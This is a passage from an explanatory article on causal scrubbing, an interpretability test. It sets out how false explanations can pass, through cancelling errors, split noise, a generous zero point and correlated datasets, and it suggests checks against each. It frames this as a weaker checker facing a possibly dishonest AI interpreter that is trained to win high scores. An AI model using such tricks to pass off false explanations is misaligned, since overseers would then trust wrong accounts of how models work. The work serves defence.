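# How false or cherry-picked hypotheses can pass causal scrubbing, and how a checker can guard against them

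## What causal scrubbing tests and what the interpreter gets to choose

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by describing what its parts compute. A typical result is a claim like "these two components count the parentheses and that one checks their order". Such claims are easy to make but hard to check, and researchers have mostly checked them with experiments chosen case by case.

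Causal scrubbing is a general procedure for checking hypotheses about how a neural network works. A team of eight at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2022. The main account is Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, and *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives the same team's experiments at greater length. If an explanation of a network is right, many changes to the network's insides should make no difference to its behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all those changes together and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

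The interpreter is the person or AI system that proposes an explanation, and the checker is the person or procedure that decides whether to accept it. The checker may be less capable than the interpreter, and often will be if AI systems come to write most explanations of other AI systems. It then matters a lot whether a false explanation can pass.

### What a hypothesis consists of

A neural network can be drawn as a computational graph, in which each node is a computation and the edges show which results feed into which. An activation is the value a node takes when the network runs on a particular input. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones (the labels), so lower is better. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that somebody claims is responsible for a behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes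 circuits in large language models as small subnetworks that are mainly responsible for a given capability.

A circuit is only a list of parts. In causal scrubbing the interpreter can also state what information each part carries, and the hypothesis that goes to the checker has three components:

- A computational graph of the network. The interpreter may redraw this graph, provided that the new version gives the same output on every input in the domain. The term for that is "extensionally equal".
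- An interpretation graph, which is simpler and whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as "is the first number above 3?".
- A correspondence, which pairs each node of the interpretation graph with the part of the network that supposedly represents it. No two interpretation nodes may share a network node, and every connection in the interpretation must also exist in the network.

Any part of the network without a partner in the interpretation counts as unimportant for the behaviour.

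The correspondence pairs nodes of the interpretation with nodes of the network but contains no rule for translating between their values, so the checker does not test whether an activation of 0.7 means "yes". It tests only whether two inputs that agree on a node of the interpretation are interchangeable at the matching node of the network. Redwood Research thought this weaker test was enough for the hypotheses that interpretability researchers care about, but conceded that it would not eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

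### Running the test

In the toy example from the original causal scrubbing write-up, each input consists of three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and a label that is True or False. Nodes A, B and C in the network feed node D, and the loss compares D with the label. The interpreter claims that A computes whether z1 is above 3, B computes whether z2 is above 3, and D takes the OR of the two. The interpreter also claims that z3 and C do not matter.

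The inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both have z1 above 3. If the claim about A is right, the checker can run the network on the first input with A's activation from the second, and the network's behavior should be preserved. The checker can also swap D's activation, because the OR is true on both inputs, but not B's, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. Under the hypothesis, C and the z2 and z3 that flow into A are unimportant, so the checker can take their values from any input.

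Each of these moves is a resampling ablation: the checker replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input from the dataset. Causal scrubbing performs as many of them as the hypothesis permits, in one go, working backwards from the output. One pass through the toy network might run as follows (the first two inputs are the authors', the rest are made up to complete the pass):

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7, True). Its label is the answer against which the checker will score this pass.
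2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on the OR, say (8, 0, 4, True).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with D's input on whether z1 is above 3. It is, so (4, 1, 9) will do. For B, draw one that agrees with D's input on whether z2 is above 3. It isn't, so (2, 3, 5) will do. For C, draw anything.
4. Feed A its z1 of 4, with z2 and z3 from a random further input. Feed B its z2 of 3, with the rest again from a random input.
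5. Compute A, B, C and D from these ingredients and record the loss against the label True.

The checker repeats this many times and averages the losses to get the scrubbed loss. On each pass, the network runs on a mix of inputs, five in this example, and the reference input contributes only its label. To make this easier to picture, the network can be redrawn as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A swap at a node is then a change to the copies upstream of it.

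If the hypothesis is right, the patchwork is harmless because A still outputs "above 3", B still outputs "not above 3", and D is still true. Now suppose the real threshold in A is 5. The intact network still gets the reference input right because B fires on the 6. In the scrubbed pass, A receives a 4 and B receives a 3, so neither fires, D is false, and the loss jumps. The recursive resampling exposes the wrong threshold without anyone designing an experiment for it, because it gives B an input that doesn't make B fire and so doesn't hide A's error.

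Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that a hypothesis calls unimportant with activations from other inputs. It was also common to set them to zero or to their average, but Chan and colleagues object that those methods test the wrong claim. An interpreter who calls a component unimportant usually means that it carries none of the information about this particular input that the behaviour needs. The network may still rely on the component having its usual range of values. Chan and colleagues give the example of a network with three modules, trained so that the third takes over whenever the second drops out. Setting the second module to zero triggers this backup, so the second module looks useless. Pasting in its value from another input doesn't trigger the backup, and performance falls, which shows that the network depends on the second module.

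A related tool is the interchange intervention, which is central to the theory of interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025). Like causal scrubbing, it copies part of an activation from one input's run into another's, but the checker also makes the matching change in the explanation and tests whether the network and the explanation then give the same output. In the paper's worked example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or both mismatch. If only the first pair matches, the answer is False. When the checker copies in the activations for the second pair from an input where that pair matches, the explanation predicts that the output changes to True. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the explanation agree. Causal scrubbing instead compares the network with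 itself, before and after swaps that should change nothing, and uses the interpretation graph only to determine which swaps those are.

### From scrubbed loss to a percentage

A scrubbed loss of 0.52 means little by itself. The usual remedy is to rescale it as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (shuffled-label loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled-label loss − original loss)

The original loss, which is the intact network's loss, scores 100%. The shuffled-label loss, which comes from pairing the network's outputs with the labels of random other inputs, scores 0%. These scores correspond to two trivial hypotheses, that everything in the network matters and that nothing in it does. Scores can also be above 100% or below 0%.

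The zero point is generous, because a network that is nearly always certain does terribly once its labels are shuffled, much worse than a forecaster who knows nothing and expresses that uncertainty. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the choice by saying they want to explain why the network makes its guesses. They also warn that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses. Their main experiment shows how large an effect the zero point has.

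### Three cases where the test did its job

The clearest demonstration uses a graph whose workings are known. A separate group of researchers used Redwood's code to build a graph that adds the first two of four digits, then the third, then the fourth. For the input 4, 9, 6, 1, it returns 20. The researchers then wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added, and scrubbed each with 10,000 resamples. All 24 orders give the right total, so the totals alone can't distinguish the hypotheses.

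The true ordering had a scrubbed loss of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits also gave a loss of 0, as expected, because the first node holds the same sum either way. For the other orderings, the loss was higher and rose with the number of intermediate sums the hypothesis got wrong. For example, if the interpreter claims that the first node holds the sum of the last two digits, the checker replaces that node's value with values from inputs that have the same last two digits but different first two, so the total comes out wrong.

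The Redwood team's first real test of causal scrubbing was on a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers, each with two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a sequence. The team had already worked out by hand a hypothesis about how the network does this task. In their hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. They tested increasingly detailed versions of this hypothesis, using 2,000 scrubbed inputs for each.

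| What the hypothesis covers | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| The three heads, without the "starts with an opening parenthesis" check | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The three heads, with that check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
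| All of it together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The scores change as one would want in a test. Adding a missing check raises the score from 88% to 93%. Adding detail lowers it, because a more detailed claim permits more swaps, and each small inaccuracy can then reduce the score. The last hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in a single pass. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate, and that the explanation missed pathways or got some features slightly wrong.

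The full hypothesis recovers 72% of the loss, which is less than a forecaster would recover by ignoring the string. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" would produce a loss of roughly 0.57 (assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention), or about 87% of the loss recovered. The scrubbed network does retain some real information, since it is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. Its loss is high because it gives wrong answers with great confidence. A checker who receives a percentage should therefore ask for the raw losses behind it. A few months later, in a comment on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret these numbers and called his earlier belief that he knew what they meant a substantial mistake.

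The second subject was a two-layer, attention-only language model. Some of its heads do induction. For example, the model reads "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If "Durs" comes up again later in the text, an induction head looks back to what followed "urs" and predicts "ley". In the standard account of this mechanism, one head in the first layer copies each token's predecessor forward, and the induction head matches the current token against those copies. This account recovered only 35% of the loss.

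Here, scrubbing the induction heads' three inputs separately showed which parts of the hypothesis were weak. The account of what the heads copy held up (90%), the account of where they look was weaker (79%), and the account of what they look for was poor (51%). The revised hypothesis let the heads match on three consecutive tokens, let more information through from the current position, and separately treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. It recovered 86%. Redwood Research believed that it would have been significantly harder to develop such a precise hypothesis, and to have confidence in it, with ad hoc checks alone. That seems fair, since the original explanation was respected and had looked fine before it was measured.

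### Why it looked like a check that needs no trust

Before causal scrubbing, a researcher who understood both the explanation and the network had to judge the explanation themselves. The Redwood team wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where the programmer states a property and a tool generates the tests. In causal scrubbing, the swaps follow mechanically from the claim, so the interpreter cannot substitute gentler ones afterward, and a bolder claim leads to a harsher test.

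Redwood Research meant causal scrubbing to do more than check colleagues' work. Its list of intended uses includes automated searches through spaces of hypotheses and training AI models to produce highly rated explanations. Chan and colleagues hoped for a procedure that would work "without having to rely on the good will" of whatever process came up with the hypotheses. That amounts to trust-free verification, in which a checker can rely on the verdict even if the interpreter that supplied the claim is ill-intentioned and far more capable than the checker.

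The original post warns that causal scrubbing does not guarantee the rejection of a hypothesis that is "importantly false or incomplete", and gives two examples. In one, the hypothesis ignores the parts of a network that suppress a heuristic, so it overstates how much the heuristic contributes. In the other, the swaps draw two correlated terms independently, which can reduce harmful noise and make the scrubbed network look better than it should. The longer write-up adds that the method does not work like a proof checker. If a hypothesis is true, the swaps should do no harm, so harm counts against it. But false hypotheses can also predict no harm, so a lack of harm does not show that the hypothesis is true.

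This is normal in science and not much of a worry for an honest researcher. The risk to a checker facing a stronger interpreter depends on how much freedom the interpreter has to steer towards a false hypothesis that happens to predict well.

### What the interpreter gets to choose

Quite a lot of room, as it turns out, and all of it within the rules.

The interpreter picks the behaviour and the metric. Causal scrubbing explains the average of a function over a set of inputs, and the interpreter can choose any function, though it is usually the loss. The interpreter also chooses the reference points for the percentage. In the induction experiments, 0% stood for the loss of the model with its induction heads fed from random other text, rather than the loss with shuffled labels. That loss was 0.213, against 0.160 for the intact model. The 35% and the 86% are shares of this 0.053 gap, so they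 cannot be compared with the 72% from the parenthesis network. The researchers had a sensible reason for this baseline, since they wanted to explain only the induction heads, and they stated it openly, but a reader who saw only the percentages would not know about it.

The dataset matters at least as much, since every swap draws on it. If no two inputs share the property that a claim is about, scrubbing can't test the claim. The parenthesis network was trained partly on tricky strings designed to fool other models, and it did poorly on them. The team left those strings out and scrubbed only on random ones, "mostly to make our lives easier." For induction, they kept only text ending in tokens for which induction tends to help. Both choices are normal research practice, and both mean that the score applies only to inputs the interpreter chose.

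The interpreter also chooses how to redraw the network graph. Any version that computes the same outputs is legitimate, so the interpreter can split a component, merge several, or write an activation as "my estimate plus the remaining error" and call the error unimportant. The parenthesis experiments began by collapsing the whole transformer into five nodes. Such rewrites are necessary because the components engineers built may not match the units the network computes with. But the choice of graph also determines whether two unimportant pieces get their replacement values from the same random input or from different ones, which can change the scrubbed loss. Chan and colleagues call the freedom to rewrite one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

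The interpreter also chooses the interpretation graph and the correspondence, which is unavoidable because they are the explanation. But this lets the interpreter decide how finely to describe each part, and move a claimed feature from one component to another until the score improves.

The interpreter's last choice is how many hypotheses to try before submitting one, and the submission doesn't show that number. The induction work went through an initial hypothesis and five refinements, which scored 35%, 62%, 76%, 91%, 86% and 89%. The team deliberately accepted the drop from 91% to 86% because they preferred a more specific claim to a higher score. They published the whole sequence, but another interpreter could publish only the 91% result, and the checker would see just a hypothesis and its score.

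Researchers can end up with a false hypothesis that passes the test without acting in bad faith. The Redwood team recommended running the test in the inner loop of research, adjusting the hypothesis and watching the score. They also experimented with a generalised version in which gradient descent, the automatic optimisation used to train neural networks, could search for hypotheses. Such a search keeps whatever scores best, so it would choose a false hypothesis that recovers 95% because of a convenient dataset or a lucky rewrite over a true but incomplete one that recovers 86%. An AI model trained to produce highly rated explanations would learn to do the same. Shlegeris wrote that if the tests had returned numbers like 95%, he would have been intuitively sympathetic to the view that the explanation was basically correct.

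## Errors that cancel in the average score

Causal scrubbing compares the network's average loss when it runs normally with its average loss after the swaps. If the swaps allowed by a false hypothesis raise the loss on half the inputs and lower it by the same amount on the other half, the changes cancel, the two averages match, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

It helps to split the change into two parts. Let G be the average gain, meaning the amount by which the swaps lower the loss on some inputs, averaged over all inputs. Let H be the average harm, worked out the same way. Then

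scrubbed loss = original loss − G + H

and the checker sees only the difference between H and G. A hypothesis that does no harm gets the same score as one that does a lot of harm and an equal amount of good. There is a natural limit, because most losses can't go below zero, so G can't be larger than the original loss. If a network is right every time, the swaps can't improve it, and any harm shows up in full. If it makes a lot of mistakes, a false hypothesis has plenty of room.

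### Two cases where the averages match

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), who scrubbed the 24 orderings of the digit sum, also built two small examples of cancellation in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. In the first, the inputs are the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally common. The correct answer is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network returns the first bit, but the interpreter claims that it returns the second.

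Under this hypothesis, the checker can replace an input with any input that has the same second bit. If the reference input is 01, the replacement is 01 or 11 with equal chance, so the network outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance. The correct answer is 1, so the scrubbed network is right half the time, whereas the intact network always gets this input wrong. The other inputs work the same way:

| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Loss before | Average loss after | Change |
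|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With 10,000 resamples, Scheurer and colleagues measured a scrubbed loss of 0.51, against 0.50 for the intact network, and attributed the difference to sampling noise. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered. But the percentage is undefined here, because shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.50 and the formula divides zero by zero. The XOR can't be predicted from the first bit alone, so this network does no better than chance, and the hypothesis that nothing in it matters would also pass.

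The second example doesn't have that weakness. Each input is a list of numbers and the label is their sum. The last number is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The network adds everything up correctly and then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The interpreter claims that the last number doesn't matter, so the checker draws it from another input:

- 25% of the time, a −1 replaces a 1. The output drops by 2, which happens to correct the network's mistake, and the error is 0.
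- 50% of the time, the number stays the same and the error is still 2.
- 25% of the time, a 1 replaces a −1. The output rises by 2 and the error is 4.

The average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as the original loss. Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss on a network that performs much better than chance.

This works because the network always overshoots by enough. If it added 1 instead of 2, the three errors would be 1, 1 and 3, and scrubbing would raise the average from 1 to 1.5. Even with the original network, squared error would reveal the problem, because scrubbing raises that loss from 4 to 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 6. An interpreter who can pick the metric after seeing the results can pick the one that hides the fault.

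Scheurer and colleagues conclude that cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly on the task, and they advise caution with networks that don't generalise well. They don't say how often cancellation happens in trained networks.

### Swaps that give the network the answer

The Redwood team had already published a stranger case, in an appendix to its original post, in which a false hypothesis makes the network look far better than it is. The task is to guess the last bit of the hash of a number. A hash function scrambles a number so thoroughly that its output looks random to anyone who hasn't done the calculation. Each game is easy or hard, with equal chance, and the payoffs are:

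| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | +10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes. In an easy game, a blind guess scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so the network guesses. In a hard game, a blind guess scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, so the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average score over both modes is 0.25.

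The interpreter now claims that the network outputs its guess in easy games and the correct answer in hard ones. The second half is completely false. To test the claim, the checker replaces each input with a random input for which the hypothesis gives the same output. If the network's blind guesses are 0 and 1 equally often, half of the replacements come from easy games and half from hard ones.

When the reference is a hard game, the hypothesis gives the correct answer, say 1. If the replacement is another hard game, the network still answers "I don't know" and scores 0. If the replacement is an easy game, the network guesses 1 in it, so the output is correct and scores 10. The average for hard games is therefore 5. When the reference is an easy game, half of the replacements preserve the original guess, which is worth 0.5, and the other half produce "I don't know", so the average falls from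 0.5 to 0.25. Over both modes, the scrubbed network scores (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625, more than ten times the intact network's score.

No part of the network has learned anything about hashes. The correct answers come from the hypothesis, and they reach the output because the checker uses the hypothesis to select the replacements.

A careful checker would notice this false claim, since the scrubbed score of 2.625 is far from the intact network's 0.25. But if the same network also had a real mechanism that added 2.375 points a game, the interpreter could leave it out of the hypothesis, and the scrubbed score would match the intact network's. A search that keeps the hypothesis with the highest score, rather than the one closest to the intact network's, would choose the false claim even without that omission.

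### Noise that shrinks when it is split

Networks often store more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with each other. For most purposes, this interference is random noise that makes the network's answers a little worse. Redwood Research warns that a hypothesis can reduce this noise by breaking up correlated terms, and a small model shows how much error this can hide.

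Suppose the correct answer is a + b, where b is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. The network outputs a + b + e, where e is unrelated noise with mean zero and variance 1, so its mean squared loss is 1. An honest interpreter claims that the parts computing a and b matter and that e is unexplained. When the checker swaps in the noise from another input, the loss stays at 1 because that noise has the same variance, so the hypothesis passes, as it should.

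A dishonest interpreter starts by rewriting e as e/2 + e/2, which is allowed because the sum is the same on every input. If the hypothesis has the checker draw the two halves from different inputs, each contributes a variance of 1/4, for a total of 1/2. This halves the variance of the noise without explaining anything. The interpreter then claims that b is unimportant too, so the checker swaps in the value of b from another input. The swapped value is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, which adds 0.5 to the loss.

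| Hypothesis | Loss from noise | Loss from b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: a and b matter, e is noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Split the noise, keep b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Split the noise, leave out b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last hypothesis omits a working part of the network and gets the same score as the honest one. With ten pieces instead of two, the noise would fall to 0.1, which frees 0.9 for omissions.

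The Redwood team found this problem in the parenthesis network. Head 2.1 detects positions where the nesting fails. When the team drew the head's input at each position from a separate string, the scrubbed loss was 0.97 (77% recovered). The team then made the claim more specific by splitting the input at each position into four parts and drawing each part from its own string. The extra swaps should have made the test harsher, but the loss fell to 0.69 (84% recovered).

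The team attributes this to some strings that pass the nesting test at a position but still carry a trace there of being unbalanced. The head picks up the trace, and the split partly cancels it. The team judged the improvement illegitimate. The network's own loss was only 0.0003, so the swaps could gain almost nothing over the intact network. The gain came from undoing harm that the hypothesis itself had caused. So when a network is near-perfect, a false 100% is ruled out, but a mediocre score can still be too high.

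### Components that work against each other

Errors can also offset each other inside the network, on a single input. Redwood Research gives the example of a network with a heuristic that doesn't always apply and other components that counteract it. Researchers found such components in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, when they studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and others, called negative name movers, make that name less likely. On sentences where copying is correct, the negative name movers only make the prediction worse.

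In an example with invented numbers, the copying heads raise the score of "Mary" by 3, the negative heads lower it by 1, and an unnoticed third mechanism raises it by 1, for a total of 3. The interpreter explains only the copying heads, and the checker runs everything else on unrelated sentences, where it raises and lowers the scores of other names. "Mary" still scores 3, so the explanation seems complete. The interpreter credits the copying heads with the third mechanism's effect, and nobody looks for that mechanism.

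The discussion of Redwood's appendix includes an extreme version. A network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), with one component for each term, and the interpreter describes only the first. If the checker computes the other two on the same random input, which is the default for unimportant parts that feed the same node, they cancel exactly. The scrubbed output then equals the original on every input, even though the explanation omits two thirds of the network. No metric that compares outputs can catch this omission.

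### Average the losses or compare example by example

Most of the other failures look fixable. The checker can average the absolute value of the change in loss on each example, instead of comparing two averages.

| Case | Average before | Average after | Average change per example, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (loss) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum with offset (loss) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hash game (score) | 0.25 | 2.625 | 2.875 |

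Any of these would make a checker suspicious. It is essential to ignore the sign of each change, because gains and losses can cancel. One commenter on the work of Scheurer and colleagues suggested a signed-rank test, which checks whether paired changes lean in one direction. That test would detect nothing in the XOR and offset cases, where the gains and losses are perfectly symmetric.

A second option is to ignore the labels and compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the intact network's. If the outputs are probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out that, unlike causal scrubbing, the related methods they examine, including the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues,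 measure the error on each input before averaging, which is stricter.

Redwood chose the average on purpose. One of the causal scrubbing authors later wrote that the team should have presented the method as a way to compute a strong prediction of a hypothesis, rather than as a test of it. The prediction is that all the swaps together won't change the average output. The argument for the average in the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* is that researchers often want to explain the average itself. For example, they might want to know why a model does well on a validation set (data held back from training), hoping to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. If they had to match full outputs, they would have to explain all the interference, including random interference that has no bearing on that question. The Redwood appendix gives the example of an untrained network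 with random weights, which does nothing interesting. An explanation that had to match its outputs would still need to account for all of them.

In the noise example above, suppose the checker measures the mean squared distance between the original and scrubbed outputs. The honest hypothesis gets 2, because the difference between two independent draws of noise has twice the variance of one draw. The hypothesis that splits the noise and leaves out b also gets 2, because the original noise contributes 1, the two half-draws together contribute 0.5, and b contributes 0.5. This stricter metric gives the honest hypothesis a poor score and still doesn't distinguish it from the false one.

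The critics in the same discussion were not persuaded. They argued that if an interpreter claims part of a network computes one function, and it really computes that function plus something else, the claim is wrong and the metric should reflect that. Otherwise an interpreter can invent hypotheses and dismiss their faults as small random fluctuations. One critic gave the example of an explanation that says the network uses only the sign of some activation. Doubling the activation should then leave the outputs unchanged. If the outputs do change, the explanation is wrong even if the average loss happens to stay the same.

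The critics' best point is that an explanation can have a good average loss on the test set and still fail at Redwood's own goal of predicting behaviour on new data. A heuristic that barely affects that average may be crucial on other data, and leftover memorisation that adds only harmless noise on the test set may ruin performance elsewhere. An explanation that treats both as noise will then predict the wrong behaviour.

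Scheurer and colleagues agreed that comparing outputs would be an improvement but thought that some cancellation could remain, since the checker still averages over examples. The critic's argument is stronger, because divergences are never negative and so can't offset each other. Their average is zero only if the outputs match on every example. Averaging can still hide a large divergence on a few rare inputs among thousands of small ones.

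The critics' position seems safer for a checker who doesn't trust the interpreter, because the interpreter decides what counts as noise. But strictly requiring outputs to match would reject many good explanations. It makes more sense to keep the average as the main score and require the interpreter to explain large changes on individual examples. Researchers at Redwood seem to have moved in this direction too, since they told Scheurer and colleagues that they had begun to look at the loss on individual samples.

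A checker can sometimes distinguish random noise from a missing mechanism by holding the reference input fixed, scrubbing it many times with fresh replacements, and averaging the outputs. In the noise example, the honest hypothesis then gives an average output of a + b, which is correct, while the false one gives a, which is off by 0.5 on every example. This method takes many more runs, and it works so cleanly here only because the noise averages to zero.

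### How the zero point flatters a score

Whichever comparison the checker uses, converting it to a percentage can hide a great deal. With shuffled labels as the zero point, the full parenthesis hypothesis scored 72% despite doing worse than a constant guess, which has a loss of 0.573. If the constant guess becomes the zero point instead, the same experiments look like this:

| What the hypothesis covers | Loss | Score, shuffled labels as 0% | Score, constant guess as 0% |
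|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, without the "starts with an opening parenthesis" check | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Three heads, with that check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| The same, plus how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| All of it together | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The hypotheses rank in the same order in both columns, which fits Redwood's advice to use the percentage only for comparisons. But adding the missing check looks like a small refinement on the first scale, from 88% to 93%, while on the second it takes the explanation from nearly worthless to about half complete.

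One of the authors raised the constant-guess comparison in a comment and accepted that the original post should have included it. The author still considered the result quite meaningful, because a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's overconfident outputs should do much better than a constant guess. A calculation supports at least part of this claim. If a forecaster took only the scrubbed network's yes-or-no answers and gave each one 82% confidence, to match their accuracy, the loss would be about 0.47, which is better than the constant guess's 0.573, though not by a wide margin.

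The defence doesn't justify the 72%, though, because that percentage doesn't describe the rescaled network. Another comment in the thread said that nobody else can be expected to care about numbers worse than a rock's without very extensive justification. A checker can ask for the loss of the best constant guess alongside the other two reference points.

### Signs that a checker can see

The easiest warning sign to check is the network's own loss on the test inputs, which caps the average gain and therefore the harm that can go undetected when the score looks perfect. The cap is 0.0003 for the parenthesis network and 2 for the sum with offset. It is large for a language model predicting ordinary text, because even a good model often assigns a low probability to the actual next word.

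Scores above 100% deserve as much suspicion as low ones, since no true hypothesis predicts that random swaps will make a network better at its task. So does any group of inputs on which the scrubbed network beats the intact one, whatever the overall score. It is also suspicious when a more detailed version of a hypothesis scores higher than the vaguer version it came from, as happened with head 2.1. The improvement can be real if the added detail also corrects a mistake, but if the detail only permits more swaps, the higher score is probably not evidence of a better hypothesis.

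A checker can also break the loss down by type of input, starting with whatever the hypothesis calls unimportant. In the sum with offset, the scrubbed loss averages 1 on inputs that end in 1 and 3 on inputs that end in −1. If the last number didn't matter, as the hypothesis claims, both averages would still be 2. In the first parenthesis experiment, the overall loss was 0.52, but it was 1.31 on balanced strings and only 0.25 on unbalanced ones, because the scrubbed network was strongly biased towards answering "unbalanced". Adding the missing check lowered these losses to 0.65 and 0.18.

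These signs appear only if the swaps change the output for some inputs. In the sin(x) example, the swaps never change the output, so the loss stays the same for every input and every group. The checker can detect the omission only by drawing the two ignored components from different inputs, so that they no longer cancel, and the submitted hypothesis gives the checker no reason to do that.

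## Who chooses the inputs on which the hypothesis is tested

Causal scrubbing takes the activations it swaps in from runs on the dataset, so a false hypothesis fails only if the dataset contains inputs that expose it. An interpreter who supplies both the hypothesis and the dataset therefore decides how hard the test is.

### How the dataset decides which inputs are equivalent

If two features always occur together in the dataset, they sort it into the same groups of interchangeable inputs, so the checker makes the same swaps whichever feature the interpreter names. Redwood Research acknowledges this limit and adds that when two features are highly but not perfectly correlated, the test still largely fails to show that an interpreter has mistaken a detector of one for a detector of the other.

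Suppose a network always correctly classifies reviews as positive or negative, using an activation that tracks sentiment. The interpreter claims that this activation tracks the topic, film or restaurant. In the interpreter's dataset, every film review is positive and every restaurant review is negative, so the output stays correct when the checker replaces the activation for one film review with its value on another film review. The error rate after scrubbing is 0%, compared with 50% for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

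The checker then adds negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews until all four combinations are equally common. A positive film review's replacement now comes from a negative film review half the time. The error rate rises to 50%, and the hypothesis recovers 0%.

Most real datasets lie in between. Suppose both topics are equally common, and a share p of the reviews on each topic follow the original pattern. The scrubbed output is wrong when one of the two reviews in a swap follows the pattern and the other breaks it, so the error rate is 2p(1 − p). The loss recovered is 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)², which is the square of the correlation between topic and sentiment.

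| Reviews that follow the pattern | Error rate after scrubbing | Loss recovered by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 96% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 81% |
| 90% | 18% | 64% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

If one review in a hundred breaks the pattern, a completely wrong account of the activation still scores 96%. Each of these exceptions gets a replacement that follows the pattern 99% of the time, so the scrubbed network misclassifies 99% of the exceptions but only 1% of the other reviews. A checker can see the problem at once by scoring the exceptions separately, as long as the test inputs include a few.

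*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a general problem with the same two features. Testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires observing one change while the other stays fixed. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a whole class of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart, and the interpreter has merely picked one.

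### Claims that no swap can test

Some claims are so specific that the dataset has no second input to swap in. Redwood Research's example is a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text on the web fits. The algorithm draws a replacement at random from the inputs that agree with the reference, including the reference itself. When no other input agrees, it always draws the reference, so the swap changes nothing and the claim passes.

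The same happens in a milder form whenever groups are small. In a group of k inputs, one draw in k returns the original input, so with groups of two, half the swaps change nothing. The problem is worst for continuous features. If the interpreter claims that an activation stores a temperature to six decimal places, almost no two inputs will share a value, and the swap at that node will do nothing, whatever the activation really stores. Redwood Research lists the need for exactly equal values as a limitation.

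A checker who knows to look for this can easily guard against it by asking what share of the swaps at each node brought in a different input, and by agreeing with the interpreter beforehand on how close two continuous values must be to count as equal.

### Explanations that hold on one set of inputs and fail on another

Researchers met this problem before causal scrubbing existed. A common way to guess what a neuron represents is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a pattern. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to those about events on particular dates, and among passages from novels, to those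 in which characters pull out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

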